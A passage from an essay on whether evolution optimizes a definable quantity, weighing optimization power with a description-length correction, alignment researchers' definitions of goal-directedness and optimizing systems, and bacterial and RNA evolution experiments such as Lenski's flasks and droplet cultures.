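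RNA can also evolve to be longer, the opposite of the shortening that looks like the main trend in the 1967 experiment. In *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* (Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2023), two cooperating genes started on separate RNAs, and a single, longer RNA carrying both evolved. Longer RNA takes more time to copy, but linked genes can't end up in different droplets when a droplet splits.

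Ranked by the number of RNA molecules, the outcomes improved in both main experiments. In 1967, the final RNA produced new molecules 15 times as fast as the original. In the droplets, the concentration of host RNA rose during the first 120 rounds, and the small parasites also became more common later in that period. Making more RNA in each five-hour round requires more nucleotides, so nucleotide use probably rose in both experiments too.

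In the droplets, a molecule's copying rate also depends on which other molecules are present, so a ranking by copying rate would have to specify them. The parasites of about 220 nucleotides copied fastest when a susceptible host was present but couldn't copy at all without one. They became rare in the second half of the experiment, when parasites of about 500 nucleotides dominated.

Gene copies and inclusive fitness also differ in the droplets. The host whose replicase copied all five kinds of RNA helped its competitors, including the parasites. Its inclusive fitness depends on how closely related the RNAs in a droplet usually are and on how much of its own copying it gives up by helping. Mizuuchi and colleagues measured how well each host's replicase copied each RNA, but those measurements don't give either quantity.

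## Can simplicity pick out one ordering?

Anyone who knows what evolution produced can write an ordering that ranks exactly that result highest. Evolution gets a perfect score on such an ordering, but so does any other process, such as a landslide, when the ordering is written to fit its result. These orderings tend to be long because they have to spell out the result, while "more gene copies is better" is short, so preferring simple orderings might rule them out. Whether simplicity can choose among gene copies, inclusive fitness, complexity and dissipation is less clear, because the orderings based on them are all fairly short.

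### Subtracting an ordering's length

No ordering can score higher than one chosen after the fact, which always reaches the maximum the baseline allows. This maximum is −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the baseline probability of the actual outcome x. One of Keefe and Szostak's random proteins scores about 36.5 bits for binding ATP, but 346 bits when the ordering puts its exact sequence first and ties all the others for last.

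One proposed remedy is to subtract an ordering's description length from its score. This correction combines standard results from probability and coding theory, but it isn't part of Yudkowsky's measure.

For a single ordering fixed in advance, an outcome drawn from the baseline has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵇ of scoring b bits or more. The outcomes that score at least b bits are exactly those that rank at least as high as the lowest-ranked one among them. Because that lowest-ranked outcome itself scores at least b bits, their total probability is at most 2⁻ᵇ.

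Now suppose someone may choose any ordering after seeing the outcome. Each ordering is written as a computer program, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. If fair coin flips supply the bits one at a time, they produce a given program of length L with probability 2⁻ᴸ. At most one program can come up, so these probabilities sum to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality.

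The chance that an ordering of length L scores at least L + g bits is at most 2⁻ᴸ × 2⁻ᵍ. Adding this up over all orderings gives

P(some ordering beats its own length by g bits or more) ≤ 2⁻ᵍ.

If the baseline is right, even a search through every possible ordering therefore has less than one chance in 1,000 of finding one that beats its length by 10 bits. Statisticians make a similar correction when they run many tests and report only the most striking result.

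An ordering chosen in advance needs no such deduction. Keefe and Szostak decided to look for proteins that bind ATP before they ran their experiment, so their score remains 36.5 bits. If they had tested the proteins for every property they could think of and then noticed the binding, they would have had to subtract the bits needed to name it. Even the phrase "binds ATP" takes about 43 bits in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, which is more than the score. All the proposals about what evolution optimizes came from people who already knew what it had produced, so the deduction applies to them.

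The correction also removes optimization power wrongly credited to genetic drift. In a population with 20,000 copies of a gene, drift alone will eventually leave only descendants of one copy. Whichever copy it is, ranking outcomes by the share of its descendants gives a score of 14.3 bits. But specifying that copy among the 20,000 also takes 14.3 bits, so the corrected score is zero.

The same applies to the minimum of 36.5 bits for the winning variant in the 1967 RNA experiment, since naming one molecule out of 100 billion also takes 36.5 bits. The variant's true score is much higher, and the excess remains after the correction.

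### Why after-the-fact orderings can still tie

Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely outcomes. The table compares an ordering that takes 40 bits to describe with two after-the-fact orderings.

| Ordering | Score | Length | Score minus length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit ordering | 90 bits | 40 bits | 50 bits |
| After-the-fact, for an outcome with no short description | 100 bits | about 100 bits | about 0 bits |
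| After-the-fact, for the outcome that scores 90 by the 40-bit ordering | 100 bits | about 50 bits | about 50 bits |

In the second row, the correction works as intended, as it does for most outcomes. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) shows by counting programs that fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits. Fewer than one in 2⁵⁰ of these outcomes therefore has a description shorter than 50 bits.

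The third row is a problem. An outcome that scores 90 bits is among the best 1,024 in the 40-bit ordering, so one can identify it by describing that ordering in 40 bits and giving the outcome's position in about 10 more. An ordering that puts only this outcome at the top takes little more than that to describe, so it has the same corrected score as the 40-bit ordering.

This trick works for any ordering, as long as a program can compute the baseline. Some ordering chosen after the fact always scores about as well as its best rival. The correction removes that ordering's unfair advantage, but doesn't make it score worse than its rivals.

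Grünwald and Vitányi discuss the same problem in choosing a model for data. There are two ways to describe a long string that has a 0 in every odd position and random digits in the even ones. One is to describe the set of all strings with 0s in the odd positions, then say which member it is. The other is to describe a set that contains only that string. Both take about the same number of bits in total, but the first separates the pattern from the noise. The theory they describe breaks the tie by choosing the set with the shortest description.

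The same rule would select the 40-bit ordering over the 50-bit one in the table, but it doesn't always reject the after-the-fact description. Grünwald and Vitányi report that for some strings, the simplest adequate set contains essentially only the string itself.

A version of the inequality appears in arguments about intelligent design. *Proving a theorem of Ewert, Marks, and Dembski* (2014) gives a short proof that −log₂ p(x) − K(x) reaches α bits with probability at most 2⁻ᵅ, where K(x) is the description length of the object x. Ewert, Marks, and Dembski, who are proponents of intelligent design, call this quantity "algorithmic specified complexity". It is nearly the same as the corrected score of an after-the-fact ordering. The post is scathing about their formalism but confirms the theorem. It also objects that bits of improbability and bits of program length seem like "apples and oranges".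 The Kraft inequality partly answers this objection, because it allows 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ to be treated as a probability.

A high value, like the creationists' figure for a rabbit, is evidence against random assembly, but it doesn't favour a designer over natural selection. When the baseline is absurd, a high corrected score shows only that the baseline is absurd.

### Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence

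Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, faced the same problem when she tried to define intelligence from behaviour alone. She describes an agent by its policy, the rule that determines what it does after any history of actions and observations. Every policy is the best one for some utility function and some prior, meaning a set of beliefs about the environment, so being optimal in this sense doesn't show that a policy is goal-directed. The utility function can reward exactly what the policy does, or the prior can include the belief that any other behaviour leads to disaster.

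Kosoy's definition charges for both kinds of cheating. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ) + g.

Here K is description length, and D(ζ) measures how far the prior departs from a universal prior, which gives some probability to every environment a program can compute and more to simpler ones. Any policy that does this well must take at least g more bits to describe than the goal and the beliefs together. Kosoy notes that if the utility function and the prior are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and simpler policies more likely under the baseline.

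A critic objected that any policy can still count as maximizing a reward, because adding only a small "wrapper" to the policy turns it into a reward function that rewards doing what the policy does. Kosoy replied that this reward function is as complex as the policy, so g is close to zero. For g to be large, the policy has to be much more complex than the goal.

The critic then argued that this could never happen, because anything that shortens the description of the reward would also shorten the description of the policy. Kosoy answered that this is true of the contrived reward, but that other rewards can be far simpler than the policies needed to maximize them. I think she is right about that, provided that computing time counts toward complexity.

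Chess shows why running time matters when measuring complexity. A program that recognizes checkmate can be tiny, while a neural network that plays well may have a billion adjustable numbers. But a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game if it had unlimited time, so by length alone, perfect play is hardly more complex than the rules.

Kosoy therefore proposed a combined measure that also counts running time, memory, and the time and memory needed to prepare the program. The measure uses the logarithm of time, so searching through all n-bit strings adds about as much as writing down n bits. She later found that her definition can work without these extra terms, because a universal prior is uncomputable and no program can compute the best policy for it.

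*PreDCA*, a summary of a later proposal by Kosoy for an AI that infers its user's goals, contains something closer to the correction for orderings. An agent has the utility function U with a probability proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well).

Taking logarithms turns this into optimization power minus description length, plus a constant. A utility function that scores 20 bits higher than another is about a million times as probable.

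A commenter on the summary worried that if all sequences of actions are equally likely under the baseline, the selected utility function will be one that requires acting exactly like a copy of the person's brain. Another commenter agreed and calculated that each extra action written into the utility function adds 1 to its length but divides the probability in the denominator by N, the number of available actions.

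That calculation seems to mix up units. Specifying one of eight actions takes 3 bits and adds 3 bits to the score. The contrived function gains only if a short description covers a lot of behaviour, but anyone whose brain takes fewer bits to describe than a lifetime of actions would meet that condition. In that case the worry is justified, for the same reason that after-the-fact orderings can tie.

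### A baseline that favours simple outcomes

The commenters' solution was to change the baseline so that simple policies are more likely. Evan Hubinger, another AI alignment researcher, had suggested something similar for optimization power in general. He first extended the measure from single outcomes to whole systems by comparing a system with a device that picks at random from the best fraction q of the options. The system's optimization power is −log₂ q for the largest q at which the device does at least as well as the system. A system that matches a random pick from the best tenth scores 3.3 bits.

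Hubinger then proposed a universal prior as the baseline, so that each extra bit of description roughly halves a policy's probability. A good result therefore counts for more when it requires a complex policy. Kosoy commented that comparisons between different utility functions should also correct for the length of each function's description, and Hubinger agreed.

With this baseline, choosing an ordering after seeing the outcome gains nothing. If an outcome takes 50 bits to describe, its baseline probability is about 2⁻⁵⁰. An ordering that puts it alone at the top scores about 50 bits, but describing that ordering also takes about 50 bits, which are subtracted from the score.

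The same baseline also removes almost all of the score from the other orderings. If an ordering has length L and a program can apply it to a finite list of outcomes, a slightly longer program can go through the list and print the best one. The baseline therefore gives the best outcome a probability of about 2⁻ᴸ or more. That outcome ranks at least as high as whatever happened, so no outcome can score much above L bits by this ordering, and subtracting L leaves about nothing. This is close to the difficulty that first led Kosoy to penalize computation time.

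Counting computation time toward a description's complexity would make a big difference to the RNA experiment. "The 550-nucleotide RNA that copies fastest" is a short description, but finding that sequence by brute force could mean testing 4⁵⁵⁰ candidates. On Kosoy's scale, that search adds about 1,100 bits, as many as it takes to write out the sequence. Fast-copying RNA would no longer be simple, so an ordering by copying speed could keep a large score.

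Even then, a universal prior would be a strange baseline for evolution, because how briefly something can be described has little to do with what would happen without optimization. An RNA made of 550 identical nucleotides has a very short description, so the prior makes it fairly likely, although unselected copying would almost never produce it from the virus's RNA. A reader raised a similar problem with Hubinger's proposal. Even a policy that takes up trillions of pages has a short description if someone in a very simple universe writes it down in a prominent place, because the description only needs to say where to find it.

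### The four readings after the correction

For evolution, it is more useful to keep drift or undirected change as the baseline and subtract the ordering's length from the score. That length is small compared with the scores of whole organisms. By England's figures, a new *E. coli* bacterium scored about 27 billion bits for having its amino acids in place. An ordering that counts them has to specify the proteins, which can be done roughly by writing out the bacterium's genome. At 2 bits for each of 4.6 million base pairs, that takes 9.2 million bits, or 0.03% of the score.

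An ordering constructed after the fact for a whole biosphere would have to specify far more than one genome. The four readings are much shorter, since a textbook can define any of them in a page or two. If the detailed result has no short description, the correction favours the four readings over an ordering that lists that result.

Simplicity does much less to separate the readings from one another. Each reading comes in several versions, such as the number, share or survival of gene copies. Suppose biologists agreed on a list of 16 orderings that included all these versions. Specifying any one of them takes 4 bits. A researcher who tried all 16 and reported the best score would have to subtract 4 bits from it, but so would anyone who preferred a different ordering from the list. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their ranking.

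In the population with eight equally likely outcomes, specifying one of only four orderings takes 2 bits. Subtracting this from the scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 bits leaves 1, 0, −1 and −2. The remaining bit for gene copies is weak evidence, since one of four orderings could easily put the observed outcome first by luck.

The gene-copy reading ranks outcomes by a variant's share, so it also requires specifying the variant, and the bits this takes must be subtracted from the score. In a genome the size of *E. coli*'s, specifying a change to a single letter takes about 24 bits, 22 of them for its position. If a mutation starts as one copy among a billion bacteria and takes over, it scores about 30 bits against drift, which leaves about 6 after the subtraction. This is still some evidence of selection. In a population of 10 million, the same takeover would score about 23 bits, so none would remain.

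Inclusive fitness has no such blank, but it needs a definition of relatedness. Functional information needs a named function, and dissipation needs a choice between total entropy and the rate of entropy production. Counting the words needed to state each requirement gives some idea of its length, but the count depends on the vocabulary.

Suppose a language has 1,024 words, so each word takes 10 bits to specify. Inclusive fitness and entropy production can each be defined in five words, one of which is "relatedness" for the first and "entropy" for the second. A breeder's dictionary has "relatedness" but not "entropy", which has to be replaced by eight words. The definition of inclusive fitness is then 50 bits long and that of entropy production is 120. A physicist's dictionary has "entropy" but not "relatedness", and if "relatedness" also takes eight words to explain, the lengths are swapped.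 If both orderings score 150 bits, subtracting the breeder's lengths leaves 100 bits for inclusive fitness and 30 for entropy production, while subtracting the physicist's leaves 30 and 100.

How we record outcomes can matter even more than the vocabulary. If an outcome is a list of genomes, a short program can count the copies of a variant, but it can't calculate how much heat the organisms gave off. Heat is easier to calculate from a list of atoms and their movements, but counting genes then requires a program that recognizes them, the task England gave to an imaginary microbiologist.

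Generality doesn't guarantee a shorter description either, though it led Tyler to prefer entropy production. The corrected scores also don't have to produce a single winner. If the optimization power measured under each of two orderings exceeds that ordering's description length by 100 bits, evolution has done surprisingly well by both. *PreDCA* assigns probabilities that make the candidates compete, but only because its rule assumes an agent has one utility function to find.

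### How much the choice of language matters

Any general-purpose programming language can run a translator for programs in another, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length to an object's shortest description. Grünwald and Vitányi call this the invariance theorem. The limit is the same for every object, so it becomes unimportant when descriptions are very long. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that the exact description length of a single object is "not very meaningful".

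The limit is a strong argument against long after-the-fact orderings, but it gives little help in choosing between short ones. A translator of 10,000 bits hardly matters when one ordering is a billion bits longer than another, but it could easily reverse the result when they differ by 70 bits.

People disagree about how serious this is. In an online debate about whether any system can be described as a utility maximizer, one participant argued that physics limits the choice of language. Some languages are too complicated for any physical system to run, and nearly all the rest, in this view, lead to the same judgments about which goals are natural. A system that just follows rules could count as maximizing some function of the whole history of the universe, but describing that function might take 2^(10⁸⁰) bits, and any language that made the description short would itself be astronomically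 complex.

The other participant replied that even a short translator leaves a lot of room for disagreement. A 100-bit translator could change a goal's probability by a factor of about 10³⁰. They also doubted that strange goals need such enormous descriptions, since one could point to an existing lump of matter and define a goal by what it does.

Each argument seems to be right about different cases. In any practical language, a complete list of the world's organisms will be longer than the definition of inclusive fitness, unless the designer built the list into the language. But a biologist and a physicist using ordinary languages can still disagree about which of the four readings is shortest.

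Agreeing on a language before looking at the evidence would prevent anyone from designing one to favour a particular ordering, but it wouldn't make the agreed language the right one. Description length is also hard to use in practice, because no program can calculate it for every object. A program that specifies an ordering gives only an upper limit on the ordering's description length, since a shorter program may exist. Grünwald and Vitányi suggest using ordinary compression software as a substitute, but they say the results then depend on the chosen method and can't be called objective.

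### Simplicity and the preferences behind behaviour

Simplicity can fail to pick out one ordering even when an observer knows everything about how an agent behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an AI that tries to infer a person's goals from complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. They split the person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

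Any reward function can fit the behaviour if the planner is odd enough. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Watching more games doesn't show which is true if we know nothing about the planner.

One might hope that the true combination is the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd ones that are about as simple as any:

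- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these combinations from a description of the behaviour. Every correct combination must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than these. The second combination contains an after-the-fact ordering, and it scores well on simplicity for much the same reason that such orderings can tie after the length correction.

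Reversing the signs also produces a rival explanation. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, then the opposite planner fits it too when paired with the negated reward function. The reversal adds only a few bits to the description, so simplicity can barely distinguish what people want from what they want to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a reasonable account of what humans want is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds. The formal results apply only to languages in which the basic steps, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes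 a language reasonable.

Kosoy hopes to avoid their conclusion by requiring agents to be good at pursuing their goals. She conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy would have a fairly definite utility function, meaning that other candidates would recommend nearly equally good behaviour. She later said that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work.

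Optimization power avoids the reversed signs in a similar way, by assuming that the process moves toward outcomes ranked higher in its ordering. In the population with eight outcomes, the winning outcome scores 3 bits by gene copies but 0 bits if the ordering is reversed. But for someone who thinks evolution is *bad* at reaching its goal, a low score doesn't refute the goal. Lotka's claim that selection maximizes energy flow "so far as compatible with the constraints" is hard to refute for a similar reason, because a low energy flow can be attributed to the constraints. A fair measure of complexity would have to count the constraints as well as the ordering.

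Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, which concern what people value or how rational they are and can't be supplied by observation alone. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. Sober's distinction between the traits selection is for and the traits that merely come with them gives biologists a comparable assumption. Experiments can establish which traits caused an organism to leave more offspring, but not that only those traits should count toward evolution's goal.

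## Can robustness to changed conditions pick out one ordering?

Several short orderings can pass a test of simplicity, so some writers on optimization look at what happens when circumstances change. On their view, a process optimizes a quantity if it still raises that quantity from different starting points, around new obstacles or in different surroundings. Orderings chosen after the fact usually fail this test on a second run. For example, an ordering that ranks a landslide's final arrangement of rocks highest fails if the next slide starts one metre to the left, because the rocks won't land in the same places.

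### Flint's optimizing systems

The AI researcher Alex Flint proposed the best-known version of this idea. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, toward a much smaller target set, and that keeps doing so despite disturbances.

One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program corrects the new number and still reaches the same answer. A satellite is different, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A growing tree qualifies, since it can lose branches, or even its whole trunk, and still grow toward full size.

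Flint focuses on robustness, whereas Yudkowsky measures improbability. If the target set makes up a thousandth of the basin, and the baseline makes all configurations in the basin equally likely, then reaching the target scores about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. A system that reached the target once by luck would get the same score, but it wouldn't return there after a disturbance.

The target has to be small. Otherwise total entropy would easily be the best candidate, because an isolated system drifts toward maximum entropy from any starting point and after any disturbance. Flint points out that nearly all possible configurations of the universe are already close to maximum entropy, so the target is almost as big as the basin. He concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

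In a review posted under the essay, the reviewer argues that Flint's concept is just what mathematicians call an attractor, and that recovery from disturbance is a redundant condition because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin of attraction only gives it a new starting point. The reviewer thinks an agent must also be able to steer toward a goal in a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

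Evolution seems to have something like this robustness to changed conditions, since mutation and selection operate in hot springs as well as in human guts. But the organisms that do well in a hot spring would die in a gut, so no fixed set of configurations can be the target in both places, though a quantity such as fitness might be.

The test also has to disturb evolution, not just an organism. Flint says that natural selection may have produced the tree but isn't what makes it grow. A tree's recovery after being cut is therefore evidence about the robustness of trees, not of evolution.

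### Bottle caps and livers

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, another AI researcher, Daniel Filan, objected to definitions under which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. He counts Yudkowsky's measure among these definitions. His first counterexample is a cap that keeps water in a bottle. If an open bottle had a one-in-a-thousand chance of still being full after a year, the cap would score about 10 bits for keeping the water in, even though it is only a rigid object.

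Filan admits that this example isn't decisive, because Yudkowsky can exclude anything that is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. So he adds the example of his liver, which is complicated and which he needs in order to earn money, but which isn't optimizing his bank balance. He makes a similar point about evolution in the comments. Holiday Inns wouldn't exist without natural selection, but he treats it as absurd to trace natural selection back to an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns.

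Requiring robustness excludes the bottle cap as an optimizer. Flint replies that a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. One of Filan's commenters imagines a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle whatever people tried, whereas an ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances.

The liver is a harder case. Flint says that a person earning money and the economy together form an optimizing system, but that the question of which part does the optimizing may have no answer. Another commenter suggests a more useful answer, that the liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health. This could be tested with an owner who retires on a fixed pension. His health no longer affects his income, but his liver still cleans his blood.

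Comparing what happens with and without a system can also miss real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrows a type of thought experiment in which a backup would have produced the same result. Suppose selection makes a population of bacteria grow faster, but a technician would have swapped in equally fast-growing bacteria if it hadn't. Growth would have been just as fast without selection, even though selection caused the faster growth.

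### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the ice got worse and the mouse slid the wrong way three quarters of the time, it would do better to head left, and a mouse that learned this would switch.

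Kenton and colleagues tell ends from means by cutting the links between causes and effects. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position is only a means. The cheese is an end if the mouse keeps responding to changes in where the cheese is likely to be, even when getting it has no further effects.

A thermostat fails the test because it wouldn't change its behaviour if the heater started cooling the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. By the same reasoning, a population that evolves over many generations could pass even if no single bacterium in it would.

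To test two orderings against each other, experimenters can look for conditions in which two quantities that usually rise together no longer do, and see which one selection still raises. Bacteria are convenient for this because they breed quickly and experimenters control their food.

### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Each lives in a flask of dilute glucose solution. Every day, researchers move 1% of the liquid to a fresh flask, where the bacteria double about 6.6 times before the glucose runs out. The researchers also freeze samples, so they can revive the ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. All twelve populations evolved to outgrow the ancestor.

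The solution also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't grow on when oxygen is present. Only one of the twelve populations evolved this ability, after more than 30,000 generations.

The twelve flasks are like twelve runs of one program with different random disturbances, since mutations arise in a different order in each. Selection raised fitness in every run but produced growth on citrate in only one, so of the two, only fitness passes this robustness test.

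Optimization power could give the opposite impression. Suppose that without selection each population had an even chance of becoming fitter than the ancestor, which is an overestimate because most mutations with any effect are harmful. If we rank outcomes by the number of fitter populations, the outcome in which all twelve improve scores 12 bits. Now suppose each population had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving growth on citrate without selection. If we rank outcomes by how many populations can do this, a single success scores 16.3 bits. Growth on citrate gets the higher score even though it evolved in only one of the twelve flasks.

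The citrate is also a problem for Lotka's view that selection increases the flow of energy through living things, because it was a source of energy that eleven populations did not use for tens of thousands of generations. But Lotka had allowed that a suitable variant might take time to arise, and in the one flask where one did, it spread.

Lenski's experiment can't separate fitness from the rate of energy use. Bacteria that grow faster on glucose generally use it up faster too, so both rise together in all twelve populations.

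### Bacteria in separate droplets

To separate them, experimenters have to break the link between growing fast and leaving more descendants. Bachmann and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, did this with *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used to make cheese. They grew it in tiny droplets of watery food surrounded by oil. Each population grew from one cell and had its droplet's food to itself.

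The group's later review, *Public goods and metabolic strategies* (Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2016), explains why this changes what selection favours. In a shared flask, fast cells eat the food before slow ones can get it. In a droplet, a slow cell loses nothing by growing slowly. The experimenters then mix the droplets' contents and divide them up again, so a cell that makes more offspring from the same food will seed more droplets in the next round. There are millions of droplets, and each usually holds no more than 100 cells at the end, so a new mutant has little chance to arise inside a droplet and take food from its neighbours.

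The strains that evolved in the droplets grew more slowly but had a higher yield, producing more living material from the same food. Their mutations altered how they took up glucose and shifted them from making mostly lactate to making a mixture of products. According to *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, the lactate route gives a cell two molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose and the mixed route gives three. Researchers also put ordinary *L. lactis* into droplets with a strain that lacked the gene for the lactate route. This mutant, which was slower but more efficient, became more common over repeated transfers.

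Which of two strains wins can change with the growing conditions. In a simplified example, a fast strain doubles every hour, a thrifty one doubles every hour and a half, and they start in equal numbers. After six hours in a shared flask with plenty of food, the fast strain has grown 64-fold and the thrifty one 16-fold, so the thrifty strain's share falls from 50% to 20%. In droplets with enough food for 40 fast cells or 60 thrifty ones, the thrifty strain's share instead rises to 60% after one round and 98% after ten.

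The table scores these contests on the assumption that one of the two strains must take over, and that under the baseline each is equally likely to do so.

| What ranks higher | Shared flask, fast strain wins | Droplets, thrifty strain wins |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| More glucose used per cell per hour | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| More cells per unit of glucose | 0 bits | 1 bit |
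| More descendants in those conditions | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the terms of *Discovering Agents*, speed and yield look like means of producing more descendants. Selection stopped favouring speed once speed no longer had that effect, and began favouring yield once yield did.

The droplets are good evidence against the claim that selection always raises the *rate* of dissipation, at least if glucose use is a fair proxy for dissipation. *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield* points out that the number of offspring matters more than speed in isolated natural habitats with little food, as well as in the laboratory.

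It is unclear which strain dissipates more energy in *total*. If the deadline comes after the food has run out, both strains have used all of it. The thrifty strain gets more ATP from each glucose molecule, but it may not give off less heat, because cells turn much of the energy they spend into heat. The two routes also make different products, so they release different amounts of energy. Comparing the totals would require measuring the heat from each kind of droplet.

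A similar experiment with *E. coli* turned out differently. When *E. coli* has plenty of glucose, it turns some of it into acetate, which is a less efficient use of the sugar. Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021), in *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, expected droplets to favour bacteria that made less acetate. After 53 transfers they examined 90 samples and studied one improved strain in detail. It made as much acetate per unit of glucose as its ancestor, but produced 9% to 13% more living material, depending on the measure. Its cells were 11% smaller and 23% more numerous, and it grew 39% *faster* on glucose.

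Rabbers and colleagues attribute the difference partly to *E. coli*'s ability to eat its waste acetate once the glucose is gone, which *L. lactis* can't do with its own waste products. *E. coli* cells also shrink while growing on acetate, so the same amount of material makes more of them. Part of the extra speed came from a mutation that repaired a defect in how the ancestor made some of the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

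The evolved *E. coli* grew 39% faster than its ancestor, with a yield about 11% higher, so each gram of bacteria used glucose roughly a quarter faster if the higher yield applied while glucose lasted. A dissipation-rate ordering therefore ranks the evolved *E. coli* above its ancestor, but probably ranks the evolved *L. lactis* below its ancestor. The number of cells produced from the available food rose in both species. The *E. coli* result comes from only one closely studied strain, but it shows that selection for yield needn't slow bacteria down.

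### Is fitness robust by definition?

A critic could say that the last row of the table was bound to win, because if "fitter" means "leaves more descendants", whichever strain took over would have counted as fitter. The ranking in that row also changes between columns, with the fast strain first in the flask and the thrifty one first in the droplets. An ordering that can change like this may be an after-the-fact ordering.

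One reply is that fitness is a tendency to leave descendants, not the number actually left. Bettencourt and colleagues give the example of a well-camouflaged butterfly that is eaten before it breeds, while a conspicuous one survives by luck. Counting offspring would make the conspicuous butterfly fitter. Philosophers who hold the *propensity interpretation* say that fitness depends on an organism's physical traits and its environment, much as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On this view, a fitter trait can fail to spread, as happens whenever drift eliminates a helpful mutation.

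Bettencourt and colleagues think their own definition of fitness removes the circularity. Their two-task example makes this doubtful. They divide the organisms' growth factors, 2 and ½, by their sum, 2.5, and treat the results, 4/5 and 1/5, as probabilities. These probabilities come from the reproductive rates, so they can't explain those rates.

Predicting fitness from an organism's design is more convincing. Anyone who knew that one strain got three ATP molecules from each glucose molecule and the other got two could have predicted the winner in the droplets. But such predictions can fail. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* reports that models in which cells maximize yield often got the chemistry of real cells wrong. Fast-growing yeast, for example, turns some of its glucose into ethanol, even though burning all of it would give more ATP. According to the same review, maximizing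 speed is probably a better fit for cells in shared cultures.

Researchers can also measure fitness in one contest and use it to predict the result of another. Lenski compared evolved bacteria with their ancestor, although each successful mutant only had to beat the bacteria living in its flask at the time. If variants outcompeted one another in a cycle, many takeovers could leave a population no better against the ancestor. The definition of fitness therefore doesn't guarantee improvement against the ancestor, and it is an empirical finding that all twelve populations improved.

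These replies only partly succeed. When Rabbers and colleagues' prediction failed, they concluded that they had misjudged what makes *E. coli* successful in droplets, not that selection had failed to raise fitness. It's hard to think of a result that would have led them to the second conclusion. A failed prediction from design can refute a claim about a particular trait without refuting the general claim that selection raises fitness.

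Fitness measured in advance, by contrast, gives predictions that can clearly be wrong, but it applies only to conditions like those of the measurement. For example, someone who saw the fast strain win in a flask would bet on the wrong strain in droplets. This is manageable for optimization power, since one can fix the conditions, measure fitness in them and only then run the experiment. Evolution in a flask and evolution in droplets then each have their own ordering and score.

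Even under fixed conditions, fitness has to be defined. Rabbers and colleagues' mathematical model divides the logarithm of a population's growth by the time it takes to run out of food, so for the same growth, running out sooner means higher fitness. By that measure, *E. coli* does best when it turns some of its glucose into acetate. In the droplets, however, only the final number of cells mattered.

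### Which changes count

Robustness always has limits. Flint's ball will still reach the bottom of the valley after a push, but not if someone turns it into a cube. Evolution's tendency to increase fitness has limits too. Drift can overwhelm selection in a small population, which is probably one reason *Buchnera* lost so many genes. If the environment changes every few generations, selection may never catch up. Someone who allows enough changes like these could conclude that evolution doesn't optimize anything, but if the only changes allowed are different mutations in the same flask, fitness, speed and glucose use all pass the robustness test.

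The result also depends on which quantities the investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model leaves out the real end, their method will label whatever leads directly to it as the end. Someone who recorded only speed and yield would conclude that bacteria pursue speed in flasks and yield in droplets. If they also recorded the number of descendants, speed and yield would both turn out to be means. Adding gene copies might show that the number of descendants is a means too.

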